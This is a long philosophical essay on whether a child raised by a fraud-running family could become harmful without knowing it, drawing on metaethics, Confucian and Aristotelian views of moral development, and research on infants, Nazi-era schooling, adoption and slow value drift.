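# Whether an innocent agent raised among harmful people could become harmful without knowing it

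## What the question asks

People learn many of their values from those who raise them, and some children grow up among people who do serious harm. Such a child may do harm herself and still sincerely believe that she is a good person. One name for this is unwitting corruption, which means developing harmful dispositions without believing that one has them or that they are wrong. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way in certain situations. The topic belongs partly to moral psychology, which studies how people acquire their values, and partly to philosophy, where ethics deals with blame and metaethics with what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true.

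In an invented example, a family makes its living by selling old people savings bonds that do not exist. They take in an unrelated newborn girl, Nell. At six she puts brochures into envelopes, at sixteen she answers the telephone, and by twenty-five she talks widowers into moving their money. She is loyal to her family, nursed an aunt through a long illness, and never cheats at cards. She thinks she is a decent person and would tell anyone so.

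### Innocent, harmful, knowing

Nell begins innocent, in the sense that she has no harmful dispositions yet. She is not yet good either, because a good person has settled tendencies, such as keeping promises or minding when someone gets hurt, and a newborn has none. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, remarks that even someone who believes in a single morality for everyone may hold that infants are subject to no moral demands. A good adult who took up fraud would have to lose some of her good tendencies, while Nell may only have to learn harmful ones.

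"Harmful" means disposed to damage other people's interests, so causing one bad result isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has harmed Mary without being inclined to harm people. Nell, by contrast, will ring the next number on her list tomorrow. She probably wishes no one ill, but she can still count as harmful.

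Philosophers who write about ignorance and blame mostly take "knowing" to require less than knowledge in the strict sense. A case of Gideon Rosen's, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why. Dorfman wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist with a long record of selling sugar to would-be poisoners. This time the chemist sells him real arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman had no good grounds for believing it was arsenic, so strictly he did not know what he was giving her, yet he seems just as blameworthy as if he had known. For reasons like this, recent writers treat awareness as true belief and ignorance as the lack of it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

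A person can also believe something without thinking of it at the time. The same encyclopedia repeats Ishtiyaque Haji's example of Tara, who believes she shouldn't drink a third gin and tonic but doesn't think of that as she drinks it. Philosophers dispute whether such a dormant belief is enough for blame, but it is enough for knowing in the ordinary sense. If Nell would admit that the work is wrong when asked frankly, her corruption is not unwitting.

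### Four things Nell might not know

Nell might not know what happens to the customers. Perhaps her parents told her that the bonds pay out after ten years, or that the state refunds anyone who loses money on them. This is factual ignorance, because she does not know that her act costs people their savings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. The pilot would stop if a mechanic told her about the lock, and if factual ignorance is Nell's only problem, she should stop once she sees a bank statement showing a customer's losses.

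Or she might know that the customers lose everything and see nothing wrong with taking it. She has heard all her life that a man who can't hold on to his money will lose it to somebody anyway. This is moral ignorance, which means knowing what an act does but not that it is wrong. The encyclopedia's example is the policemen of Battalion 101, who killed Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. They could see what they were doing, but the encyclopedia supposes, for the sake of argument, that they did not know it was wrong.

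In practice the two kinds of ignorance mix. "They're rich, they won't miss it" sounds like an attitude, but it includes a false claim about how much money they have. To find out whether Nell is morally ignorant, we would have to correct all such factual mistakes and see how much of her opinion remained.

Nell might also be wrong about herself. When a customer weeps on the telephone, she feels only impatience to get to the next call, and she puts this down to being good at her job. The distress of people outside the family hardly moves her, so she is callous, yet she believes that she is kind. This is self-ignorance, which means not knowing one's own dispositions. She can be self-ignorant even if her moral opinions are faultless, since she may think callousness is a vice and readily spot it in her cousins.

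Finally, her standards may have changed without her noticing. At eight she cried when an old man came to the door to ask for his money back, but at twenty-five she would shut the door on him, and she believes she has always seen such things this way. This kind of change requires an earlier standard. If she had adopted her family's ways so early that she never minded about the old man, she would have acquired harmful dispositions, but her standards would not have changed. She has become harmful in both cases, since she began innocent, but she has a memory that might someday bother her only if she once cried.

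A person can have one of these kinds of ignorance without the others, and correcting one may not correct the rest. Nell could see the bank statements and still have the same opinion of the customers. She could come to think the work is wrong and still believe that she is a tender-hearted woman who fell into a bad trade.

### Believing it wrong and seeing what makes it wrong

A morally ignorant person may know every fact that matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of awareness of an act's moral significance. Someone has *de dicto* awareness if she believes that the act is wrong, and *de re* awareness if she knows of the features that make it wrong, whether or not she sees that they do. Suppose this time that John knows what the button is for. His awareness is *de dicto* if he thinks "this is wrong" as he presses it, and *de re* if he thinks only that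 it will send Mary flying.

If Nell knows that the widower will lose his savings and thinks that is fair, she has *de re* awareness but no *de dicto* awareness. She could also have *de dicto* awareness without *de re* awareness, for example if a teacher told her when she was seven that her parents' business was wicked, and she believed it without knowing what was wicked about it.

The encyclopedia's definition of *de dicto* awareness is rather demanding. John doesn't have it if he believes only that there is something to be said against pressing the button, and not that pressing it is wrong all things considered. This matters for Nell, because a working fraudster is more likely to think "it's hard on them, but we have to eat" than "there's nothing whatever wrong with it." If Nell thinks the former, she is still morally ignorant by this definition, though much closer to knowing than if she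 had never had a qualm.

"Without knowing it" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, Nell is unaware of the facts that make her work wrong. The answer is then yes, because anyone can fall for a lie. On the second, which is harder to judge, she sees that her work ruins customers but doesn't think it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about which kind of awareness a person needs before she can be to blame, and whether Nell is to blame depends largely on which view is right.

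### Whether there is a moral truth for her to miss

Calling Nell morally ignorant assumes that there is a moral truth she doesn't know. Moral realists think there are such truths. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, gives the philosopher Sharon Street's definition of realism as the view that at least some facts about what people have reason to do hold independently of all our "evaluative attitudes", meaning our desires, approvals and judgements about reasons. If realists are right, Nell can be ignorant of the wrongness of fraud much as she can be ignorant of a theorem. Her whole family can be ignorant of it too, and agreeing with one another doesn't make them right.

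Realists do have to be careful about what words mean. If "decent" has come to mean "loyal to the family" in Nell's household, she speaks the truth when she calls herself decent. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Timothy Williamson on a similar case. He sees no threat to realism here, because two communities can use one word for different properties and both state truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. Nell's true statement about her loyalty does not change the fact about the fraud.

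Harman fundamentally disagrees with the realist. He thinks "wrong" is relative in the way "tall" is. George may be tall for a man and not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, full stop. Harman's argument that different people can be subject to different basic moral demands has two premises. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of nonmoral facts, a failure to think something through, or a nonmoral defect such as confusion or mental illness. He argues that a moral demand on someone gives her a compelling reason, and that a reason must be something her own sound reasoning could lead her to act on. The second premise is that some people reject a demand without having any of these failings. Harman believes that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for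 gain and are neither misinformed nor muddled. On these premises, the prohibition on killing does not apply to them. He admits that he cannot prove the first premise, and claims only that there is a strong case for it.

One of Harman's examples, from his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended" (published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015), closely resembles Nell's case. A contented employee of Murder, Incorporated learned from childhood to honour the "family" and despise everyone else, and his job now is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say that it would be wrong *of him* to kill Ortcutt, because that judgement implies that the man has reasons that could move him to refrain, and he has none.

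Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, objects that the killer would understand "you ought to kill Ortcutt" and might well act on it. If that sentence makes sense about him, so should its denial. Lomasky says that telling him he ought not to do it is useless, and that people mistake this uselessness for a logical fault. This account of what sounds odd and why is persuasive, but it is less effective against the 1978 argument, which rests on what it takes to have a reason and hardly at all on how sentences sound.

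For Nell, then, the relativist's answer depends on why she rejects the demand not to rob old people. If she rejects it only because she believes they are rich and insured, the demand binds her and she is ignorant of it. But if she would still reject it while knowing all the facts and thinking clearly, Harman would say that it does not apply to her, so she would not be morally ignorant.

Street's own position is constructivism. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Contructivism in Metaethics?* (2010), what makes it true that a person should do something is, roughly, that it follows from her point of view as someone who values things. If Ann values counting blades of grass, a calculator is a good thing for her to buy. A person can still be mistaken about her own reasons, and Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. She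 may get the facts wrong, like a creature that values its survival and is about to eat a plant it does not know is poisonous. Or she may hold a value that does not withstand examination in light of her other values.

If Nell makes this second sort of mistake, there is something she doesn't know even when she has all the facts. She would be outraged if someone robbed her aunt. If her care for her aunt commits her to some care for old people in general, the fraud is wrong by her own values and she has not noticed. But her values might also conflict outright, and then it matters which value the examination starts from. Street would start from the values a person holds most strongly, arguing that these are most the person's own. Greif objects that someone who starts from a weaker value is still valuing, so the rule cannot follow from the nature of valuing alone, as Street needs it to. The rule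 also has an awkward result for Nell. Her strongest value may well be loyalty to the family, and then her occasional pity for a customer would count as the error.

Street accepts this sort of consequence. On her view, which she calls Humean, a person who had come into the world with radically different values would have had radically different reasons. Kantian constructivists hold instead that any rational agent has reason to respect other people and to refrain from lying and stealing, and that Nell is therefore mistaken whatever she cares about.

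### What the disagreement leaves standing

None of this affects whether Nell is harmful. Harman will not say it is wrong of the contented killer to shoot Ortcutt, but he is willing to call the killer a criminal and an enemy whom the police should hunt down, and to say it is terrible that such killings happen. A relativist can say the same of Nell, and a constructivist can judge her from the customers' standpoint or from his own. They can all agree with the realist about whether she has acquired a tendency to cause old people to lose their savings.

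"Harm" is itself a value word, since to say that a person's interests have suffered is to make a claim about what is good for that person. This can make harm difficult to judge, for instance in a sect whose members gladly give up every ambition they had. It hardly matters for Nell's customers, who had plans for their money, wanted to keep it, and lost it.

The question "Could Nell do wrong without knowing it?" means different things on different accounts of wrongness. For the realist, the question is whether she could miss a fact. For Harman, it is whether she could reject a demand merely through ignorance or muddle, and for Street, whether she could fail to see what her own values require. All three can answer yes, but they disagree about which version of Nell would be doing so. If she is fully informed, clear-headed, consistent in her values and content with her work, the realist says that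 she is morally ignorant, while Harman and Street have to say that she is not. The questions about self-ignorance and unnoticed change don't raise this disagreement, because how much another person's tears move Nell, and how much they moved her at eight, are psychological facts.

### Possibility, blame and trust

People who worry about a case like Nell's often treat three questions as one: whether it could happen, whether she would be to blame for what she did, and whether a stranger should trust her. Psychology is most useful for answering the first. Blame is a question for ethics, where the best-known case is Susan Wolf's JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to share his father's cruelty. Whether to trust Nell depends on what she is likely to do next and what evidence people have about that.

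The answers can differ, because a person can be dangerous without being to blame. Lomasky imagines a man in a park who strokes a small boy's hair and frightens him. The boy's father starts to berate the man, but then learns that brain damage has left him unable to understand that he might scare a child. The father stops accusing him of wrongdoing but still reasonably thinks he is a menace to small children and needs a keeper. Conversely, if Nell left the family, paid back what she could and became scrupulous about money, she would be safe to deal with but might still be to blame for ten years of telephone calls.

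If people can become harmful without knowing it, Nell's sincere statement that she is decent gives a stranger less reason to trust her than it would if harmful people always knew what they were. It still gives some reason, and the possibility alone does not show that she is dangerous. A man deciding whether to let her manage his mother's savings has to decide now, but he can leave the question of blame unsettled for as long as he likes.

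## How an agent takes on the values of those around it

Whether Nell could turn out harmful depends partly on what she was born with. If newborns strongly dislike cruelty, her family had to overcome that dislike, and traces of it may survive in her. Her family had nothing to overcome if newborns have no moral leanings. Philosophers in China and Greece disagreed about this question in the fourth and third centuries BCE, and psychologists have more recently tried to settle a small part of it by showing puppet plays to babies.

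### What a child starts with

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, thought that everyone is born with the beginnings of goodness. He says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, before thinking of the parents' gratitude or a good name among the neighbours. He calls this feeling a sprout. In his view, people have four sprouts (compassion, shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong), which under good conditions grow into benevolence, righteousness, propriety and wisdom.

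Mencius then has to explain why so many people are bad. He says Ox Mountain once had fine trees, but it stood near a large city and people cut them down. New shoots came up after rain, but cattle and sheep ate them. Visitors who see the bare slope suppose that nothing ever grew there, and Mencius thinks people make the same mistake about a vicious man. He also says that an arrow-maker is no less kind by nature than an armourer, but the arrow-maker worries that his arrows will fail to hurt people, while the armourer worries that people will get hurt. Nell is uncomfortably like the arrow-maker, because she worries that the widower will hang up before he has agreed to anything.

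Xunzi, a Confucian of the following century, held that human nature is bad. He meant that people are born prone to envy and wanting profit and comfort, and that they will fight and rob if they follow these inclinations. They become good through deliberate effort, under teachers and rules, much as a craftsman must steam crooked wood and press it against a frame to straighten it. Xunzi also thought that company shapes people, as a weak-stemmed plant stands straight if it grows among hemp and white sand turns black in mud. In the essay "Human Nature Is Bad", he says that someone who lives among bad people hears lies, sees greedy and filthy conduct, and comes closer and closer to punishment without being aware of it. This is very nearly unwitting corruption, though the man may be unaware only of the danger he is in and still know that his conduct is wrong. Xunzi adds that good company also improves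 people without their noticing.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that nature gives people only the capacity for moral virtue. They develop it by acting, as a builder learns by building and a harpist by playing the harp. Virtue cannot be natural, he argues, because training changes people, whereas a stone falls by nature and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. He thinks the same kinds of act produce both virtues and vices, depending on whether people do them well or badly, just as playing the harp produces both good and bad harpists. He concludes that early training makes all the difference to a person's character.

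Mencius, Xunzi and Aristotle all allow that a child raised in the wrong place can become harmful, but they differ about what would be left in her. If Nell did cry at eight when the old man came to the door, Mencius would see a sprout of goodness that her family had not yet destroyed, and he would expect others to grow. Xunzi could explain the tears without any innate goodness, as the result of fright or of something a teacher had said. Aristotle would see a feeling that further training could strengthen or wear away. Mencius therefore gives the most reason to hope that an adult Nell still has some pity for strangers, and the infant experiments are relevant mainly to his view.

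### What the infant experiments found

The best-known experiment seemed to support Mencius. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up, and in others a third shape pushed it down. An experimenter then offered each baby a choice between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper. The preference disappeared when the climber was replaced by an inanimate object that did not seem to be trying to climb.

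Twenty-eight babies is a very small sample, and later attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues reported a large replication by the ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 of them gave usable data. In the social version, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In the version with an inanimate object, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither result differed reliably from chance. A *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) clarified the statistics for a side analysis of whether it mattered that a baby had watched until its attention dropped, but did not change the conclusions.

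Some researchers still think that the preference is real and that the hill scene is a poor way to find it. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a different scene, in which a puppet loses its ball and another puppet either gives it back or takes it away. They tested 141 eleven-month-olds in three experiments over video calls and measured which puppet the babies looked at. When the puppets behaved consistently, the babies looked more at the helper. Woo and colleagues also note that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find an overall preference for helpful characters even when they include the failed replications. This is some evidence for the preference, but faults in the individual studies carry over to the pooled estimate, and small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. A planned replication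 with 567 infants doesn't have that problem, although it tested only one scene.

The youngest subjects so far were about five days old. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested ninety of them at a hospital in Catania, using two looping animations of grey balls side by side. In one experiment, one animation showed a ball helping another up a slope, and the other showed a ball pushing another down. Newborns looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds, and fourteen of eighteen looked longer at the helping. A second group, who saw a ball push an inert object up or down, showed no reliable overall preference. The researchers repeated the social version in a preregistered experiment, with methods publicly fixed beforehand. The averages were 45.2 and 28.2 seconds, and again fourteen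 of eighteen newborns looked longer at the helping. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the inert object because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns.

Five-day-old babies can hardly have learned what helping looks like, so some of this attention is probably unlearned. But it may have nothing to do with morality. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the newborns may have been responding to one ball moving in line with another, and that acting *with* someone and acting *for* someone are hard to separate in a display simple enough for a newborn. Looking longer at something is also weaker evidence of liking it than reaching for it. Hamlin led the 2007 experiment and co-authored both this study and the 2026 one, so replications by other groups would help.

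Even if babies prefer helpers, the preference may not help a child in Nell's position much. Woo and colleagues also showed infants puppets that acted one way four times and the opposite way once. When the inconsistent act came last, only one of the planned analyses found a preference for the more helpful puppet, and when it came first, none did. Nell's relatives are far less consistent than the puppets, since they are kind to one another all day and ruin strangers by telephone. A baby could also learn something narrower from help than that the helper is good. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* tests whether infants attribute help to the helper's general disposition or to a tie between two particular characters, and its title indicates that they infer a tie. If that is right, Nell correctly noticed from her cot that her relatives cared about each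 other.

The evidence for an inborn moral preference therefore supports only an early tendency to attend to helping, which researchers have found with some methods but not in the largest test of the hill scene. Mencius's argument needs more than this, because a sprout is supposed to make a person feel distress at another's danger. A baby that likes watching helpers might grow up to enjoy watching them without helping anyone.

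### How the family's ways become hers

A child starts by copying. At four Nell holds a toy telephone to her ear and says "and how is your wife keeping?" in her mother's warm telephone voice. At six she folds brochures because everyone else at the table is doing it. She doesn't know what a bond is, and she learns the conduct years before she could understand any reason for or against it. Aristotle would not yet call her dishonest. He observes that writing a correct sentence at someone else's prompting doesn't make a person a grammarian, and Nell is likewise doing her small part of a fraud at other people's prompting.

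Her relatives' reactions then teach her which copied behaviors to keep. An uncle gives her a coin for each full box. When she imitates a confused old customer, the whole table laughs, and when she asks whether the old man will be sad, her mother says it's time for bed. Without anyone stating a rule, she learns that some remarks make people warm to her and others make them turn away, which matters a great deal to a small child. At this stage she may want only the coin and the laughter, and much of what she has learned might fade if she moved to a different family at seven.

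In Aristotle's account of habituation, character forms through repeated action to which other people attach pleasure and pain. He agrees with Plato that a sound education teaches people to enjoy and dislike the right things. A man who gladly abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate, while one who resents abstaining is not, even though they behave alike. Pleasure in an action is therefore the sign that the habit has formed. At sixteen Nell answers the telephone because it is her turn. By twenty-five she gets a small thrill when a hesitant customer says yes, even with nobody in the room to praise her, so the conduct is now her own. Aristotle adds that pleasures we have grown up with since infancy are very hard to remove.

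Aristotle sets three conditions for acting as a just person acts: the person must know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a firm and settled character. Similar conditions should apply to acting as an unjust person acts, and Nell meets the last more clearly than the others. She may not know what happens to the money, and she may choose the work for the family's sake. She has also gained real virtues through habit. She became loyal by doing loyal things, such as sitting up with her sick aunt, in the same house and with the approval of the same people.

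Habituation explains what Nell does and enjoys, but not why she thinks it is all right, since plenty of people have habits they disapprove of. (Aristotle's own remarks differ on whether the vicious recognise their vice.) Her opinions come largely from what her elders tell her. A child cannot check most of what she hears, and Nell's parents are right about nearly all of it. The stove is hot, the number nine bus goes to the harbour, and the dog next door does bite. When they also tell her that customers are rich, or that anyone who can't hold on to his money deserves to lose it, their record gives her reason to believe them. Her trust is sensible by the standards available to an eight-year-old, but it means she picks up both factual and moral ignorance from the same conversations.

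Aristotle relies on this sort of trust in children who grow up well. He says that someone with good moral training needs no "reason why" for the basic claims of ethics, because he already has them or readily accepts them from others. Nell didn't ask for a reason why either. She learned her views in the same way as the good child, though she was taught different ones, so it is hard to fault her for how she learned them.

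Nell's trust would eventually break down if she kept finding evidence against what she had heard, so it matters which facts and people reach her. Her parents open the letters from solicitors themselves. She knows customers only by their voices, and she doesn't hear from them again once they have paid. Her friends are her cousins. Her family need not intend to deceive her, since people in this line of work have their own reasons for hiding letters and avoiding neighbours, but the effect on her is the same. She has dozens of chances a week to learn how to reassure nervous customers and almost none to see what has happened to them six months later.

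Few families can keep this up completely. *Moral Idiots and Blameless Brutes*, a paper on Aristotle and moral ignorance, considers an infant whose family are morally corrupt criminals. On its reading of Aristotle, almost every child picks up a minimum of moral knowledge very young, because she also deals with the wider community, whose customs and laws make clear that it does not tolerate certain things. Only a child who grew up in near isolation, or in a thoroughly dysfunctional state, might miss this. Nell goes to school, watches television and knows that there are laws against fraud. It is plausible that she has heard the community's rules, but the argument gives less reason to think she believes them, since a child's family can teach her that a rule she heard from a teacher applies only to other people.

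### Germans who grew up under Nazism

In Nell's case the school and the family disagree. In Germany between 1933 and 1945, schools, youth organisations and the state all taught the same hatred to children whose families varied a good deal. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for what remained of that hatred half a century later. They used answers to seven questions about Jews from a national survey in 1996 and 2006, each on a scale from one to seven. Their sample had 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents.

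Someone counted as a committed antisemite if he or she gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4 per cent of the sample met this test. Among people born in the 1930s, about 10 per cent did, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or the decade after. With education, sex, size of town and some other factors held constant, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s cohort than among everyone else, whose share was 3.6 per cent. The 1930s cohort also averaged 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale covering all the questions, on which the others averaged 3.15.

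Age alone can't explain this, because people born before 1920 were older still and less extreme. But people born in the 1930s shared much besides their schooling, including the bombing and the hungry years after the war, and comparing birth cohorts can't separate these influences. Comparing districts helps somewhat. Voigtländer and Voth collected each district's votes for openly antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912, before the Nazi party existed. They estimate that where these parties' vote share was ten percentage points higher, the share of committed antisemites was about 4.4 points higher in the 1930s cohort and only 0.4 points higher among everyone else. This pattern would be expected if children absorbed the official hatred most readily where their neighbours already shared it, but general bitterness about the war would not obviously produce it.

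Their conclusion that schools were the main influence is less secure. They found that the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s cohort was, and they infer that schooling and the Hitler Youth mattered more. The Hitler Youth certainly taught racial ideology, which took up 45 of the 105 pages of its official training handbook. However, every child went through these institutions, so the data contain no unschooled group for comparison, and the inference rests on ruling out the alternatives that varied from place to place.

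The 1920s cohort poses a further difficulty. They spent longer at school or in the Hitler Youth and were more hostile on average, but the men were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the committed antisemites among these men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s, who did not fight, were more likely to be committed antisemites, as expected. This explanation is fairly good, although it was made after the fact.

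Practically everyone born in the 1930s had been exposed to the regime's antisemitic teaching, but about nine in ten did not meet the survey's test for committed antisemitism. This result is better evidence of which beliefs lasted than of what these people believed at fifteen, because they had since had fifty years of contrary teaching, and some must have learned what to say to an interviewer. The survey also measured opinions, and a person can hold a vile opinion of Jews without ever harming one. Still, a substantial minority held antisemitic beliefs half a century after the regime ended, and the youngest people in the group were only six when it did.

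Families seem to pass on hatred in some cases and protect children from it in others. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper by Voigtländer and Voth (2012), found evidence that antisemitic attitudes pass from parent to child. The 2015 study found more antisemitism even among people born after 1975 in towns where the 1930s cohort was especially extreme. Nazi teaching had much less effect where few voters had backed the antisemitic parties before 1914. If children take less from school when those around them disagree with it, then lessons about honesty may have had little effect on Nell. This extrapolates from towns to a single household, and from hateful lessons to decent ones.

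### Adopted children

Parents who raise their own children also pass on their genes, so when a criminal's son becomes a criminal, we can't tell how much his upbringing contributed. Nell is unrelated to the people who raised her, and adoption studies are the closest thing to research on children like her. Kendler and colleagues (2014), in *A Swedish National Adoption Study of Criminality*, used national registers to follow 18,070 adoptees born between 1950 and 1991, together with their biological and adoptive relatives. Adoptees with at least one criminal biological parent had odds of criminality 1.5 times those of other adoptees. Because their adoptive parents raised them, the difference is hard to attribute to the example set by a criminal biological parent.

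The adoptive home mattered too. Kendler and colleagues built an index of environmental risk from several facts about it, including crime among the adoptive parents and siblings and whether the parents had divorced, died or fallen seriously ill. Adoptees with a higher score were more likely to offend, and this risk added to the genetic one. But the index mixes bad example with misfortune, and a boy whose adoptive mother died may get into trouble without having learned bad values from her.

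If ten in a hundred adoptees would otherwise offend, odds 1.5 times as high raise the figure only to about fourteen. *Genetic Influences in Criminal Convictions* (Mednick, Gabrielli and Hutchings, 1984), an older Danish study, gives conviction rates for adopted sons. The comparison relevant to Nell's case is between sons with no convicted parents, of whom 13.5 per cent had a conviction, and sons whose adoptive parents alone had one, of whom 14.7 per cent did. The rate was 20 per cent when only the biological parents had a conviction and 24.5 per cent when both sets of parents did.

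This is some good news about Nell, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, adoption agencies vet parents, so few adopters had convictions (the Danish figure rests on 204 sons), and those who did were unlikely to have made crime a way of life. A father with an old theft conviction who tells his son never to steal is a poor stand-in for a family that commits fraud together at home. Second, convictions leave out the harm that a careful family teaches its children to do without getting caught.

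### Dishonest countries and delinquent friends

Harmful surroundings can be as large as a country. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations Across Societies*, had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the result. Reports of one to five paid that many units of money, and a six paid nothing. The experimenters couldn't identify individual liars, but honest reports would average 2.5 units, so they could estimate how much a group overclaimed. People in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed more.

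The national figures dated from 2003, when most of the participants were children, so their own adult cheating can't have produced those figures. But corrupt countries also differ from clean ones in wealth, schooling and how far people trust a visiting experimenter, and nobody assigned the participants to their countries at random. A correlation across 23 countries can't separate the effect of corruption from the effects of these other differences.

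How the participants cheated may tell us more about Nell than how much they cheated. They rolled twice, and the rules said that only the first roll counted. Someone who reported the better of the two would average about 3.5 units, and Gächter and Schulz found that much of the lying looked like this, while few people simply claimed five. Average claims fell short of five in every country. The experiment can't directly measure the share of honest people in a country, since a reported five may be true, but many participants evidently passed up money they could have got by lying. Those who reported the better roll had at least seen that number, and could perhaps still think of themselves as honest. Gächter and Schulz suggest that people judge how much dishonesty is justifiable by how much they see around them, and Nell sees a great deal of it.

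Research on teenage friendships comes closest to observing this process directly. In *Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships*, Dishion and colleagues (1996) filmed boys of thirteen and fourteen talking with a friend and recorded how each boy responded when the other talked about breaking rules. Boys in pairs that laughed at such talk became more delinquent over the next two years, even after accounting for how delinquent they already were. The laughter works as a reward, much like the laughter at Nell's table. But the boys had chosen their friends, and a boy who is already becoming more delinquent may choose a friend who finds rule-breaking funny.

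An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people their companions. *When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) describes a programme that randomly assigned 119 high-risk young people to different kinds of help. Some met in groups with others like themselves, led by adults who were trying to teach them self-control. Smoking and teacher-reported delinquency rose among those who had been in the groups, relative to the rest. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the groups caused the rise. But the rise was in averages, so many members may have attended every session and become no worse.

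Weiss and colleagues (2005) later pooled many trials in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youths* and found little sign that treating antisocial young people in groups generally makes them worse. This finding is less relevant to Nell, whose group meets every day without an outside adult in charge and began influencing her when she was a few days old.

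## Why a change for the worse can go unnoticed

Nell joined her family at a few days old, so she may never have had a standard by which the fraud was wrong. Suppose Owen, an honest bookkeeper, joins the family at thirty by marrying one of Nell's cousins, and takes over the accounts. The bonds appal him, and he tells his wife he will do the job for a year at most. At forty he writes the brochures himself and believes he is as honest as he was when he married.

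### Growing up with it and joining later

Owen's standards have changed without his noticing, and he could discover this by reading an old diary. A diary wouldn't help Nell if she never cared about the customers, because it would describe boxes of brochures and the coins her uncle gave her, and nothing in it would contradict what she thinks now. She would have to compare her standard with somebody else's, such as a teacher's.

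If she did cry at eight, she falls somewhere in between, but at twenty-five she may remember only that a stranger shouted and frightened her.

It is harder to explain how Owen could fail to notice the change. He knew that fraud was wrong, and nobody gave him a good argument that it wasn't. The usual explanation is that he changed slowly.

### A simple model of slow change

An example with invented numbers shows how much slowness can explain. On a scale of how much harm to strangers a person will accept, Owen is at 0 on his wedding day and the family is at 10. Every two months, his standard moves 5 per cent of the remaining way towards theirs. He notices a difference only if it is larger than 0.6.

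Owen's standard moves by 0.5 in the first period, by 0.475 in the second, and by a little less in each period after that. After *n* periods it has reached 10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). If he only compares himself with how he was two months earlier, he never notices the change, because even the largest step is smaller than 0.6. Yet after 45 periods, or seven and a half years, he is 90 per cent of the way to the family's standard.

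Now suppose he remembers his wedding day accurately. After two periods he is 0.975 away from where he began, so he notices the change, even though he is drifting just as slowly as before and is no better at spotting differences. Slowness therefore hides the change only if he has lost track of where he started. Nell has been at 10 for as long as she has had a standard, so she would find no gap even with a perfect memory.

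A moderately bad memory isn't enough to stop Owen from noticing that he has changed. If he places his old standard halfway between where it really was and where he is now, he notices at the third step instead of the second. For him never to notice, his memory would have to slide 94 per cent of the way to his present view. When he notices also depends on how large a difference he can miss. If he needed a gap of more than 3, he would notice at the seventh step with an accurate memory and at the eighteenth with the halfway one. By the eighteenth step he would be 60 per cent of the way to the family's standard, and he might not regret the change but only think that he used to be naive.

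The model leaves out a lot. Real standards probably change in sudden jumps, and Owen may have old friends who tell him that he has changed. But the model suggests one reason a much worse family might fail to recruit him. If their standard were 13, his first step would be 0.65, and he would notice it at once.

### What people remember of their old opinions

There is some evidence that people remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a popular account, describes an experiment that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973. They asked high-school students about social issues, including whether bussing children to other schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed bussing in groups, where someone secretly working with the experimenters argued against their view. Many students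 changed their minds, and when they tried to recall their original answers, they remembered something close to their new opinion. This was one experiment on teenagers more than fifty years ago, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, studied Americans who gave their views on political issues in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 answers. Their recollections resembled their 1982 views more than their actual 1973 answers. People seem to work out what they used to think partly from what they think now, assuming they haven't changed much.

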